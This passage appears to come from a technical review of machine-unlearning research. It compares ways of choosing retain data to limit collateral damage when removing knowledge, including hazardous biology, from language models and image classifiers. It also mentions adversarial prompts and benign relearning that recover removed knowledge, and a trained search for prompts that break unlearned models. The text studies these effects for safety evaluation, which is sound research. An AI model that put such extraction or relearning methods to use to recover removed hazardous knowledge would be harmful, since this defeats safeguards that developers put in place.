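| IDK | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 79.4 | 82.6 |

Chang and Lee take this as a sign that their result is robust. The finding also suggests that exact wording isn't the whole cause, since rewording a test question removes many of the characters it shared with the forget set. The reworded question still asks for the same kind of fact as the forget set. A model that has learned to withhold Rowling's date of birth may have become worse at giving dates of birth in general, however someone asks for them.

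The differences are also partly due to the starting scores. After gradient ascent, the two groups of paraphrases scored almost the same (0.313 and 0.310). The similarly worded group lost a larger share mainly because it had started higher (0.702, compared with 0.617 for the other group).

To look for a mechanism, Chang and Lee ran gradient ascent on similarly worded questions and tracked the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example affects the model's weights during training. It grew faster for other similarly worded questions than for differently worded ones. That fits their explanation, but gradients usually grow as a correct answer becomes less probable, so the growth may result from the damage rather than cause it.

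### Separating wording from relatedness

For the sets about linked people and people of the same profession, Chang and Lee selected questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less to the forget questions. This keeps shared wording from inflating the losses in those two sets. However, the main comparison has no set of differently worded questions about unrelated people, so it cannot show how much of the roughly 43% loss under gradient ascent comes from being related to the target and how much is general damage that would affect any question.

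The two kinds of similarity also differ in strength. A filled template is nearly a copy of a forget question, while two actors may share little beyond their profession. So the experiment supports the conclusion that near-copies of forget questions are at greater risk than differently worded questions about associated people, but not that wording generally matters more than topic.

### Retaining similarly worded questions

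Chang and Lee next used each of the three sets as the retain set and tested the resulting models on all three. The table gives the average percentage loss over the four removal methods, with the prediction loss as the retain loss. The top row comes from the earlier runs, which had no retain set.

| Retained in training | Tested on linked people | Tested on same profession | Tested on similarly worded |
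|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Linked people | 50.2 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| Same profession | 57.3 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Similarly worded | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.8 |

Similarly worded retain data cut the loss on similarly worded questions to 46.8%, compared with about 61% for retain sets about linked people or the same profession. It protected people of the same profession about as well as the linked set did, and better than questions about that profession. The linked set still protected linked people best. With the KL loss, similarly worded data did best on all three tests, with losses of 53.7–58.3%, compared with 59–67% for the other sets.

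The 46.8% figure probably overstates the benefit. Chang and Lee describe no split between training and test questions, so a model tested on the set it retained may have been trained on the same questions. Such overlap can't explain the good results on the other two sets, which are better evidence that the protection extends beyond the retained set.

Forgetting also differed slightly between runs. With the prediction loss, the average forgetting score was 0.675 when the retained data was similarly worded, 0.681 when it covered linked people and 0.694 when it covered people in the same profession. Small differences can matter, because in two DPO runs without retain data, the forgetting score rose only from 0.600 to 0.622 but the loss on similarly worded questions rose from 57.8% to 70.3%. A band from 0.65 to 0.75 is therefore too wide to compare retain sets precisely. Still, the 0.006 gap between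 the linked and similarly worded runs is unlikely to account for a difference of 14 points.

The benefit also depended on the removal method. Similarly worded data gave the best score on similarly worded questions in six of the eight combinations of removal method and retain loss. With NPO and the prediction loss, similarly worded data gave no benefit. The score was 0.374, compared with 0.371 for linked people, 0.409 for the same profession and 0.370 with no retain data.

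Similar wording may also make it easier to restore what a developer removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) removed ten TOFU authors and compared two kinds of harmless data that might bring back their names in later training. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors and was closer in wording to the removed questions (0.45 against 0.23 on the paper's measure). The paper's subtitle calls syntax "the hidden driver of unlearning failures". If that is right, the questions that best preserve a model's ability to answer a form of question may also be the most likely to reteach the removed answers.

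### SUITE

Chang and Lee removed everything about a person, so they couldn't test how removing only some facts about an entity affects the rest. Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a set of training and test questions, for this case. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to remove and several kinds of question to retain.

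The *semantic* questions are divided into 16 tiers, from closest in meaning to furthest. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 contains facts about the shuttle that don't concern the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 is the Columbia disaster, tier 2 the Apollo 1 fire, tier 8 the Hindenburg disaster and tier 15 the International Space Station. Tiers 0–10 each have 25 training and 25 test questions. Tiers 11–15 each have 25 test questions and no training questions, to check whether protection extends to subjects absent from training. The Salem topic has no tier 0.

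Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the proposed tiers, and people checked them. The order is a matter of judgement. For instance, Chernobyl is in tier 3 and the test flights of another space shuttle are in tier 6. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a developer working on one model could use that model to find the relevant subjects.

The *syntactic* questions have a similar form to a forget question but a different subject. For example, "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" becomes "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" These questions match the originals less closely than Chang and Lee's filled templates do. The *lexical* questions share a word with the forget set but use it in a different sense, such as questions about the depth of Challenger Deep or the maker of the Dodge Challenger. SUITE also includes general-knowledge questions.

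### What each kind of question exposed

In the Challenger experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Peleg and colleagues first used simpler training data than SUITE. All the forget questions named the Challenger, and the retained questions came only from tiers 1–5. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers in categories that were not part of that training.

| Method | Other shuttle facts (tier 0) | Distant subjects (tiers 6–15) | Same form | Same word |
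|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 |

PDU treats removal as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse forget questions and to match the original model's predictions on retained ones. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version of JensUn.

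Every method did the most damage on Tier 0, with a loss of at least 28 points. After removal with JensUn++, for example, the model refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. This limits Chang and Lee's conclusion. Similar wording may be a greater risk than a link between two people, but here it was a smaller risk than being about the same object.

Gradient difference and PDU caused large losses on questions with the same form, but RMU caused hardly any. However, on ten questions that shared the word "Challenger", the RMU model produced nonsense every time. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" without the capital, it gave plausible answers, though often wrong ones. The model had apparently learned to react to a particular token, whatever the question meant. "Challenger" is only one of ten phrases in the lexical set, which probably explains why RMU still scored 56% on the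 whole set.

Other methods failed differently on the same ten questions. JensUn put "No" into six of its answers, often repeating it, but into only two when the questions were in lowercase. NPO's answers were fluent but twice mentioned the disaster when the question wasn't about it. Gradient difference gave incoherent answers to both the original and lowercase questions.

No single measure of similarity ranked the risks correctly for all six methods. A developer who tested only questions with the same form would have judged RMU nearly harmless, and testing only questions with the same word would have missed much of PDU's damage.

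### Training on the richer data

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE, which adds tier 0, tiers 6–10, the syntactic and lexical questions, and general knowledge to the retain set. Average retention is the percentage of all of SUITE's retained test questions that the model answers correctly. "Facts still revealed" is the percentage of target facts that the model reveals in response to at least one version of a question.

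| Method | Average retention, simpler data | Average retention, SUITE | Facts still revealed, simpler data | Facts still revealed, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

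Retention improved with every method except NPO, where it fell by a point, although Peleg and colleagues write that both forgetting and retention improved for all methods except RMU. The richer data let NPO remove far more while retaining about as much, but this required a heavier retain loss. With the weight of 1 used on the simpler data, NPO's retention on SUITE was 33.1%, and tripling the weight raised it to 39.8%.

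The retain set is only one source of these gains. SUITE also adds forget questions that give the answer and ask for the event, and Peleg and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. Gradient difference, which improved the most, used a learning rate ten times higher on the simpler data, so some of its recovery may be due to gentler training.

Peleg and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the retained questions with JensUn++, leaving out one category at a time while keeping the number of training examples constant. Average retention fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the syntactic questions, 49.5% without the lexical ones and 50.0% without general knowledge. Removing the syntactic questions lowered the score on questions of the same form by only two points, from 32% to 30%, while the score on tiers 1–10 fell from 34.4% to 30.8%. This agrees with Chang and Lee's finding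 that retaining similarly worded questions can protect other material too, although the differences are small and the experiment had no version without the semantic tiers.

How training combines the two sets also matters. Peleg and colleagues paired each syntactic question with the forget question it came from, so that the model had to tell them apart by content. They paired the other retained questions with forget questions in the same format. Without pairing, the share of facts still revealed rose from 4% to 40% with gradient difference and from 12% to 28% with NPO, while retention did not change consistently. Pairing therefore mainly made the removal more thorough, and retaining similarly worded questions did not weaken the removal here.

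Including questions of the same form in training didn't always protect them. When Peleg and colleagues used NPO to remove all four topics from Qwen3.5-9B one after another, the model's score on such questions fell from 33.5% to 11.8%, and its tier 0 score fell from 40.0% to 9.3%. Its score on questions with the same word hardly changed (59% to 61%). When they removed the topics together, the model scored 30.2% on questions of the same form and 30.7% on tier 0, but it still revealed 43% of the target facts, compared with 5% after removing them in sequence.

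## Choosing retained material by closeness inside the model

Some researchers measure how close two questions are inside the model, because questions that differ in topic and wording may still depend on the same weights. They compare either the numbers the model computes for each question or how training on each would change the model's weights.

### How removing one item changes another

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the last layer computes an output from that list. In the simplest case, the output for a representation $x$ is the inner product $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $\theta$ holds the last layer's weights. Training on an item with representation $x_f$ moves $\theta$ along $x_f$, so the output for another item with representation $x_q$ changes in proportion to $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$. If the two representations are at right angles,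 the output for the second item stays the same.

Dolgova and Stich call the resulting pattern *localized collateral forgetting*. Compared with a model retrained without the forget set, the unlearned model does unnecessary damage, and most of it falls on items near the forget set. They first derive this for linear regression, with gradient ascent on a single deleted point. Let $r_f$ be the prediction error on the deleted point and $r_q$ the error on a retained point. With learning rate $\eta$, each step changes them as follows:

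$$r_f \leftarrow (1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)\,r_f,\qquad r_q \leftarrow r_q+2\eta\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle\, r_f$$

Each step multiplies the error on the deleted point by $a=1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, so that error grows exponentially, and at every step a share of it passes to the retained point. The inner product sets the size of that share. After $T$ steps, averaging over the noise in the training answers gives

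$$\text{excess loss}(x_q)\approx\sigma^2\,G^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,\qquad G=\frac{a^T-1}{\|x_f\|^2}$$

The excess loss is the squared error minus the squared error of the retrained model, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The approximation improves with more training data.

Suppose all representations have length 1, so that the inner product equals the cosine similarity, and take ten steps with $\eta=0.05$. Then $a=1.1$ and $G^2$ is about 2.54. A retained point with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted point has an excess loss of $0.81\times2.54\,\sigma^2\approx2.06\,\sigma^2$, and one with a cosine of 0.3 has $0.09\times2.54\,\sigma^2\approx0.23\,\sigma^2$. The closer point's excess loss is nine times as large. After twenty steps, both losses are about thirteen times as large as they were after ten, but their ratio is still nine. In this model, the learning rate and training time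 scale all the excess losses by the same factor, so closeness determines which retained items are harmed most.

Cosine similarity can also mislead in two ways. It ignores length, but by the formula, a representation three times as long with a cosine of 0.3 would be at the same risk as the one with a cosine of 0.9. The formula also squares the inner product, so a cosine of −0.9 carries the same risk as 0.9. A rule that protects only the highest cosines would therefore miss some of the items at greatest risk.

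### Several forget examples and random labels

Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling in logistic regression, where the model's score for an item is the log-odds of one of two answers. Leaving out weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, the score of a retained item differs from the retrained model's score by

$$\alpha_q^\top\left(z_T^{(F)}-z_0^{(F)}\right),\qquad \alpha_q=(X_FX_F^\top)^{-1}X_Fx_q$$

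The rows of $X_F$ are the forget examples, and $z_0^{(F)}$ and $z_T^{(F)}$ are the model's scores on them before and after removal. The vector $\alpha_q$ contains the weights of the combination of forget examples closest to $x_q$, which is the projection of $x_q$ onto their span. The retained item's score therefore changes by the same weighted combination of the forget examples' score changes.

With one forget example and representations of length 1, $\alpha_q$ is the cosine between the retained item's representation and the forget example's. Suppose training on random labels lowers the forget example's score from 4 (98% confidence) to 0 (50%). A retained item that also started at 4 drops to 0.4 (60%) if its cosine is 0.9, but only to 2.8 (94%) if its cosine is 0.3.

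When there are several forget examples, looking only at the nearest one can underestimate the risk to a retained item. If two forget examples are at right angles and a retained item has a cosine of 0.7 to each, their span contains 98% of the item's squared length. An item with a cosine of 0.8 to one and 0 to the other has only 64% of its squared length in the span, yet a nearest-neighbour rule would rank it as riskier.

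### Why a complete retain set does not protect new neighbours

Dolgova and Stich then add training on the correct labels of all the retained data. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, this brings the average score on every retained example back to the retrained model's score. For a new input, they split the representation into a combination of retained examples and a combination of forget examples:

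$$x_q=X_R^\top v_R+X_F^\top v_F$$

Training on the retained data determines the model's score on the first part. Random labels push its score on the second part to zero. The new input's score is therefore off by $-\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},X_F^\top v_F\rangle$, the negative of the score the retrained model would give the second part. If the retrained model gives a deleted example a score of 2, and a new input contains half of that example, its score is too low by 1.

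A larger retain set therefore helps a new neighbour only to the extent that the representations of retained items can be combined to form the neighbour's representation. The error also depends on the answers that removal trains the model to give on the forget set. If the retrained model would have been equally unsure about the deleted example, the new input's score would be correct. At least in this setting, no choice of retained examples from the original data can fully compensate for unsuitable answers on the forget set.

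### Deleting a digit and half a class of couches

Dolgova and Stich tested whether real networks behave this way by deleting the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST). They used either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling, with no retain data, and averaged the results over ten repeats. With both methods, digits whose representations were closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to a retrained model. This trend is based on only the nine remaining digits.

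The experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was more demanding. Dolgova and Stich removed the influence of half the couch training images from a ResNet-56 network and kept the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | All test images | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
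| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 70.8 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. It looked almost perfect on the full retained set, but its accuracy on retained couch images was 25 points too low. Gradient ascent did about as much damage to the couch images it should have kept as to those it should have removed. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couch images, accuracy after gradient ascent was 94.8% on all retained images but 32.4% on the remaining couch images. After influence unlearning, the figures were 97.8% and 17.6%. Retraining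 gave 98.8% on the remaining couch images.

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the retained images harmed retained couches slightly less than retained images in general, so the concentrated damage seems to come from what the other methods do with the deleted images. Random labelling did not always fit the pattern, since its accuracy on test couches was about the same as the retrained model's.

Couches share both a label and similar representations, so the table alone can't separate the two explanations. Dolgova and Stich also grouped images by their cosine similarity to the average deleted couch, measured at the layer before the output, and found the largest losses in the most similar groups. About 1,000 retained images had a similarity above 0.75. Only 250 couches were retained, so most of these images belonged to other classes.

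They also describe a quick check that needs no retrained model. A developer copies the original model, takes one gradient-ascent step on the forget set and measures how much accuracy each similarity group loses. This requires one gradient computation on the forget set and one pass over the retained data. In their experiment, the most similar groups lost the most accuracy. One step may not predict the effects of a long removal, but it lets the developer test the proxy on the actual model before relying on it.

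The last row of the table shows their remedy. They trained a small network on the 1,000 retained images nearest to the deleted couches, then used its predictions instead of random labels to train the main model on the deleted images. The main model also trained on all the retained images. When the small network was trained on 1,000 random retained images instead, accuracy on retained couches hardly changed (97.6%), but accuracy on deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained model's 47.4%. Nearby images were useful here mainly for choosing the labels for the deleted images.

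### Sampling nearby items more often

If nearby items are at greatest risk, a simple response is to train on them more often. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, do this as part of a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for refusing questions about the target and answering other questions. They call the retention part *adaptive neighbourhood sampling*. It starts from a forget set, a retain set and a model that has already had some training in refusing the forget questions:

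1. The model processes every item once, which gives each item a representation.
2. The method measures each retained item's Mahalanobis distance from the forget set. This is the distance from the forget set's average, with less weight on directions in which the forget items themselves vary widely.
3. It ranks the retained items from nearest to farthest and gives each one a weight.
4. Training draws retained items with probability proportional to their weights.

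The weight of an item $x$ in a retain set $D_r$ is

$$w(x)=1+\beta\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil\alpha|D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the retain set that gets extra weight and $\beta$ is the strength of the preference. With 1,000 retained items, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=3$, the nearest item has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and every item from the 100th onwards has 1. The nearest 100 items then make up about 22% of the draws instead of 10%. Distant items stay in the retain set, so the rule changes the emphasis without giving up general coverage.

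Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct with RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of real people that includes questions about related subjects. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The target score averages three kinds of test, one of which uses adversarial prompts designed to extract the removed knowledge. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

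| Version | Neighbours (higher is better) | Target (lower is better) | Adversarial prompts only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.6 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, neighbourhood sampling | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, neighbourhood sampling | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Neighbour scores rose by about six points, recovering roughly a quarter of the loss from the original model, at nearly the same average level of forgetting. However, adversarial prompts extracted more of the target knowledge. Xu and colleagues didn't try giving the extra weight to randomly chosen or distant items, which would have shown how much of the gain came from closeness.

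The method adds little computing time. Measuring the distances takes a single pass over the retain set, and the full method, including its other components, took 1.43 minutes per training step, compared with 1.40 for the method it extends.

Xu and colleagues chose Mahalanobis distance because it separated forget items from retained items better than Euclidean or cosine distance did. But a measure that separates the two sets well does not necessarily rank the retained items by their risk of damage. They found that nearer retained items changed more after removal, but they did not compare how well the three distances predict that damage.

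### Searching for opposed gradients

Other methods compare gradients. An item's gradient lists how its loss would change if each weight increased slightly. To a first approximation, one gradient-ascent step on the target changes the loss on another item $x$ by

$$\eta\,\langle g_x,g_f\rangle$$

where $g_x$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the item and the target. If the gradients point the same way, removing the target harms the item. If they are at right angles, nothing happens, and if they are opposed, the item's loss actually falls. Unlike a cosine between representations, a gradient also depends on the correct answer, so its sign matters.

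Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, use gradients for a developer who has seen an unwanted output and has a large training collection, but has neither a forget set nor a retain set. Their method, RASLIK, builds both:

1. It computes a gradient for the unwanted output and for every training example.
2. It compresses each gradient by taking inner products with $k$ random vectors of +1s and −1s, then shuffles the results into a fixed order and rescales them.
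3. It scores each example by the inner product of its compressed gradient with that of the unwanted output, which approximates the cosine similarity of the full gradients.
4. The examples with the highest scores become the forget set, and those with the most negative scores become the retain set.

By the formula above, RASLIK retains the items that the removal is least likely to harm. Lowering their loss also moves the weights in much the same direction as gradient ascent on the target. Retaining them should therefore mainly help the removal rather than protect the neighbours it is likely to harm.

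The results agree with this. Liu and colleagues compared RASLIK's retain set with a random one, using the same forget set, for each of the eight combinations of two models, two datasets and two retain losses. (Their discussion once describes this comparison the other way round, but their description of the results table is clear.) RASLIK's retain set improved forgetting in seven of the eight cases and retention in five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average improvements were 0.016 for forgetting and 0.005 for retention. Retention improved most when OLMo-2-7B was trained to forget a planted trigger word, from 0.511 with the random set to 0.555 with RASLIK's. When the same model was trained to forget facts about a virtual world, retention was lower with RASLIK's set, at 0.272 compared with 0.299. The retention questions were also unrelated to the target, so the experiment provides little evidence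 about close neighbours.

With compression, the comparisons take much less computation, because each one involves $k$ numbers instead of one for every trained weight. But the method still needs a gradient for every example, which takes far more computation than a single pass through the model.

### Projecting out the forget direction

Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start from the same problem and use the same compressed gradients, but choose the retain set differently. They object that an example very unlike the target isn't necessarily informative about what the model should keep. GRACE needs 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted behaviour and a mixed collection of training data:

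1. It averages the gradients of the given examples to get a forget direction $g_f$.
2. It sets aside a pool of the examples most similar to $g_f$, four times as large as the intended forget set, and chooses the forget set from this pool.
3. For each example outside the pool, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the forget direction: $g_x^{\perp}=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f$.
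4. It groups the remaining gradients into 10 or 20 clusters.
5. In each cluster, it picks ten examples one at a time, so that a weighted combination of their gradients comes as close as possible to the cluster's average.

If $g_f=(1,0)$ and an example's gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, the projection leaves $(0,0.8)$. The example can still enter the retain set, but only because of what it shares with other ordinary data. The final retain set has 100 or 200 examples and represents the different kinds of material in the collection.

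Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 Harry Potter examples among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 hazardous-biology examples among 20,000 medical ones. They exchanged the forget and retain sets chosen by GRACE and RASLIK to separate the effects of the two sets. They used Llama 3.1 8B and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model during training. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure performance on held-out ordinary examples.

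| Forget set from | Retain set from | Biology | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Changing only the retain set from RASLIK's to GRACE's raised the score by 0.01 to 0.07, while the forgetting score stayed between 0.95 and 0.98. GRACE had the best average score in six of the eight combinations of four removal methods and two models. Its largest gain over RASLIK was with gradient difference on Llama, from 0.30 to 0.46. Selection took about as long with GRACE as with RASLIK (37 and 36 minutes for biology, 25 and 26.5 for Harry Potter). At that rate, ten million examples would take almost two weeks on the same hardware.

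The projection improved forgetting but did not protect the rest of the model. Without it, the SimNPO models scored 0.01 higher on ordinary examples, but the forgetting score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 for Harry Potter. Retained items that share the forget direction counteract the removal, which is also why retaining items that are too close can be dangerous. The gain in retention more likely comes from covering the collection evenly. Bushipaka and colleagues compared GRACE with two rules that both retain the examples least like the target, but they didn't test a random retain set, which would also cover the collection fairly evenly.

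GRACE also leaves out the items most at risk according to Dolgova and Stich's analysis. The pool for Harry Potter contains 400 examples, at most 100 of them about Harry Potter, so at least 300 of the harmless examples nearest to the target cannot enter the retain set. For biology, at least 600 are excluded. The held-out test examples come from the whole collection, so the average score could hide considerable damage to these nearby examples.

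### The layer and the moment of measurement

Dolgova and Stich assume in their derivations that representations stay fixed while the output weights change, but removal in a deep network changes the representations too. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this by tracking the distances during training on part of RWKU. For 95% of retained items, the distance changed by less than 2.8%, and the rankings at different steps had a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. Measuring the distances once was therefore enough for that method. Methods that change representations more strongly, such as RMU, might give a different result.

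Closeness measured before removal also reflects what the model learned from the forget set. In one test, Dolgova and Stich trained a small classifier on the original model's representations of retained images only. It still recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, about twice the retrained model's rate. Two items may therefore be close only because the model trained on material the developer wants to remove, and they might not be close in a retrained model.

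The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Dolgova and Stich use the layer before the output, which suits their theory because the final weights act directly on it. RMU changes activations at an earlier layer, and two items that overlap there may be far apart by the end of the network. Neither Dolgova and Stich nor Xu and colleagues compare layers as predictors of damage, although a trained predictor could combine several. Using gradients avoids choosing a single layer, but they cover only the weights the developer includes. Bushipaka and colleagues used small sets of added weights in the model's attention layers, so their measure captures closeness only in those weights.

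Averaging the forget set can also hide neighbours. If the set contains two equally large groups whose vectors are at right angles, an item identical to one group has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the average. Dolgova and Stich suggest finding neighbours for each forget example or cluster separately, and Bushipaka and colleagues suggest splitting a mixed request into several removals. A developer removing both virology and hacking knowledge would need to use one of these methods.

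The retained items most similar to the removed ones do not always lose the most accuracy. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) removed 5,000 random images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. For each removed image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class. Their baseline method resets the 30% of weights most important to the removed images, then retrains those weights on the retained images. Accuracy was 0.31 points lower than a fully retrained model's on the similar images and 0.49 points lower on all retained images. The similar images lost less accuracy in ten of the eleven versions they tested.

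Their explanation is that these images have many near-duplicates in the retain set, so retraining restores them easily, while unusual images are harder to recover. The finding is consistent with Dolgova and Stich's theory, which also predicts that training on all retained data repairs the retained points. With the same baseline, accuracy on new test images fell by 2.58 points, several times the loss on either retained group. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues did not separate those test images by closeness to the forget set, so their experiment does not show whether accuracy fell more on the closer ones.

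## Choosing retained material by searching for failures

Topic, wording and closeness inside the model are used to predict what a removal will damage. A developer can instead remove the capability, test the altered model, add the questions it now fails to the retain set, and remove the capability again. This measures the damage directly, but only on the questions tested, and the next removal may cause failures on different ones.

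### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tried this on language models. They call a prompt a *knowledge hole* if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates collateral damage from intended forgetting.

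They tested four removal methods. For RMU, they used a released version of Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology knowledge already removed. They used the other three, GAKL, NPOGD and LLMU, to remove 50 harmful examples about drugs, weapons and banned substances from Mistral-7B, while retaining the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. GAKL combines gradient ascent with the KL retain loss, and NPOGD combines NPO with the prediction loss. LLMU combines gradient ascent with the prediction loss and also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts.

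A language model picked keywords from the forget examples and wrote harmless questions about them to test subjects close to the forget set. For example, if a harmful text gives instructions for mixing two substances, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. This produced 1,000 candidate questions for biology and 200 for the other forget set.

To find failures elsewhere, Ko and colleagues trained a question writer by reinforcement learning:

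1. Llama-2-7B reads a seed question and writes a new one. The seeds include both the keyword questions and general questions.
2. The unlearned model answers the new question.
3. GPT-4o mini scores the result from 0 to 10. An invalid question earns 0 and a valid question with a gibberish answer earns 10. In between, worse answers earn more.
4. Training changes the question writer so that it earns higher scores, with a bonus for variety.
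5. Every question that earned a 10 during training goes into the collection.

GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any whose answer a forget example might support. For RMU, this left only 105 of the 1,000 keyword questions and 359 of the 1,627 searched questions. Ko and colleagues suggest that so few remained because the PubMed papers in the forget set contain so much harmless biology. Finally, they thinned out similar searched questions, leaving 75 for RMU. The filter did not check how well the original model answered. The original Mistral model averaged about 6 out of 10 on the searched questions, compared with 7.3 on the keyword questions, so some searched questions may not meet the second condition.

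### Common failures and findable failures

The table gives MMLU accuracy before and after removal, and the percentage of each kind of question on which the unlearned model's answer got the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. Answers with this score are usually incomplete or gibberish. The original models' answers got this score on none of the keyword questions and at most 1% of the searched ones.

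| Method | MMLU | Keyword questions | Searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.585 → 0.574 | 45.7 | 98.7 |
| GAKL | 0.535 → 0.516 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| LLMU | 0.535 → 0.512 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| NPOGD | 0.535 → 0.536 | 31.7 | 82.3 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model's MMLU score fell by about one point, but the model failed completely on almost half the keyword questions. The difference in answer format can't fully explain this gap. The keyword questions require written answers while MMLU offers four options, but MT-Bench also requires written answers, and the RMU model's score there fell only from 7.26 to 6.96.

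The 98.7% figure means that 74 of 75 searched questions failed, but it doesn't measure how common failures are. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so the figure mainly shows that the failures are repeatable. They could have got the same percentage whether the search found one failure in every two attempts or one in every million. The keyword figure is more informative because nobody selected those questions for failing, but it applies only to questions built around words from the forget set.

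The questions found by the search show where failures can occur. For RMU, they stayed close to virology and vaccines, even though half the search's sources were general. For the other three methods, they also covered cooking, folklore and entertainment. After GAKL, the model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here". A retain set chosen by topic would be unlikely to include mushrooms when the target is drugs and weapons.

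### Repair after removal

Ko and colleagues first tried to repair the LLMU model by training it only on the failures they had found. After training with either the prediction loss or the KL loss, none of the keyword questions got the lowest score. But the rate of harmful answers to the forget prompts rose from 0% to 10% with the prediction loss and to 90% with the KL loss.

This is not surprising, because the repair had no forget loss to keep the harmful material out. The KL loss also pulls the model towards its original behaviour, which included the harmful answers. A new search still found failures after both repairs. The experiment is therefore evidence against retraining on failures after removal, but it doesn't test whether those failures would make a good retain set during removal.

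### Three rounds of repair

The iterative experiment does test this. After the first LLMU removal, Ko and colleagues replaced 700 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions in the retain set with 600 searched questions and 100 keyword questions. They ran the removal again, searched the new model for failures, and repeated the process. The retain set changed in each round but did not grow. They stopped each removal when the model no longer gave harmful answers to the forget prompts.

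| Removal | Average score, keyword questions | Lowest score, keyword questions (%) | Lowest score, newly searched questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.45 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| Round 1 | 6.15 | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| Round 2 | 2.45 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| Round 3 | 4.66 | 27.6 | 91.7 |

The improvement in round 1 seems to have spread to keyword questions that the model had not trained on. The retain set contained 100 of the 161 keyword questions, and Ko and colleagues report that the average for those 100 rose from 3.41 to 6.09. If this figure and the average for all 161 come from the same run, the average for the other 61 rose from about 3.5 to 6.2.

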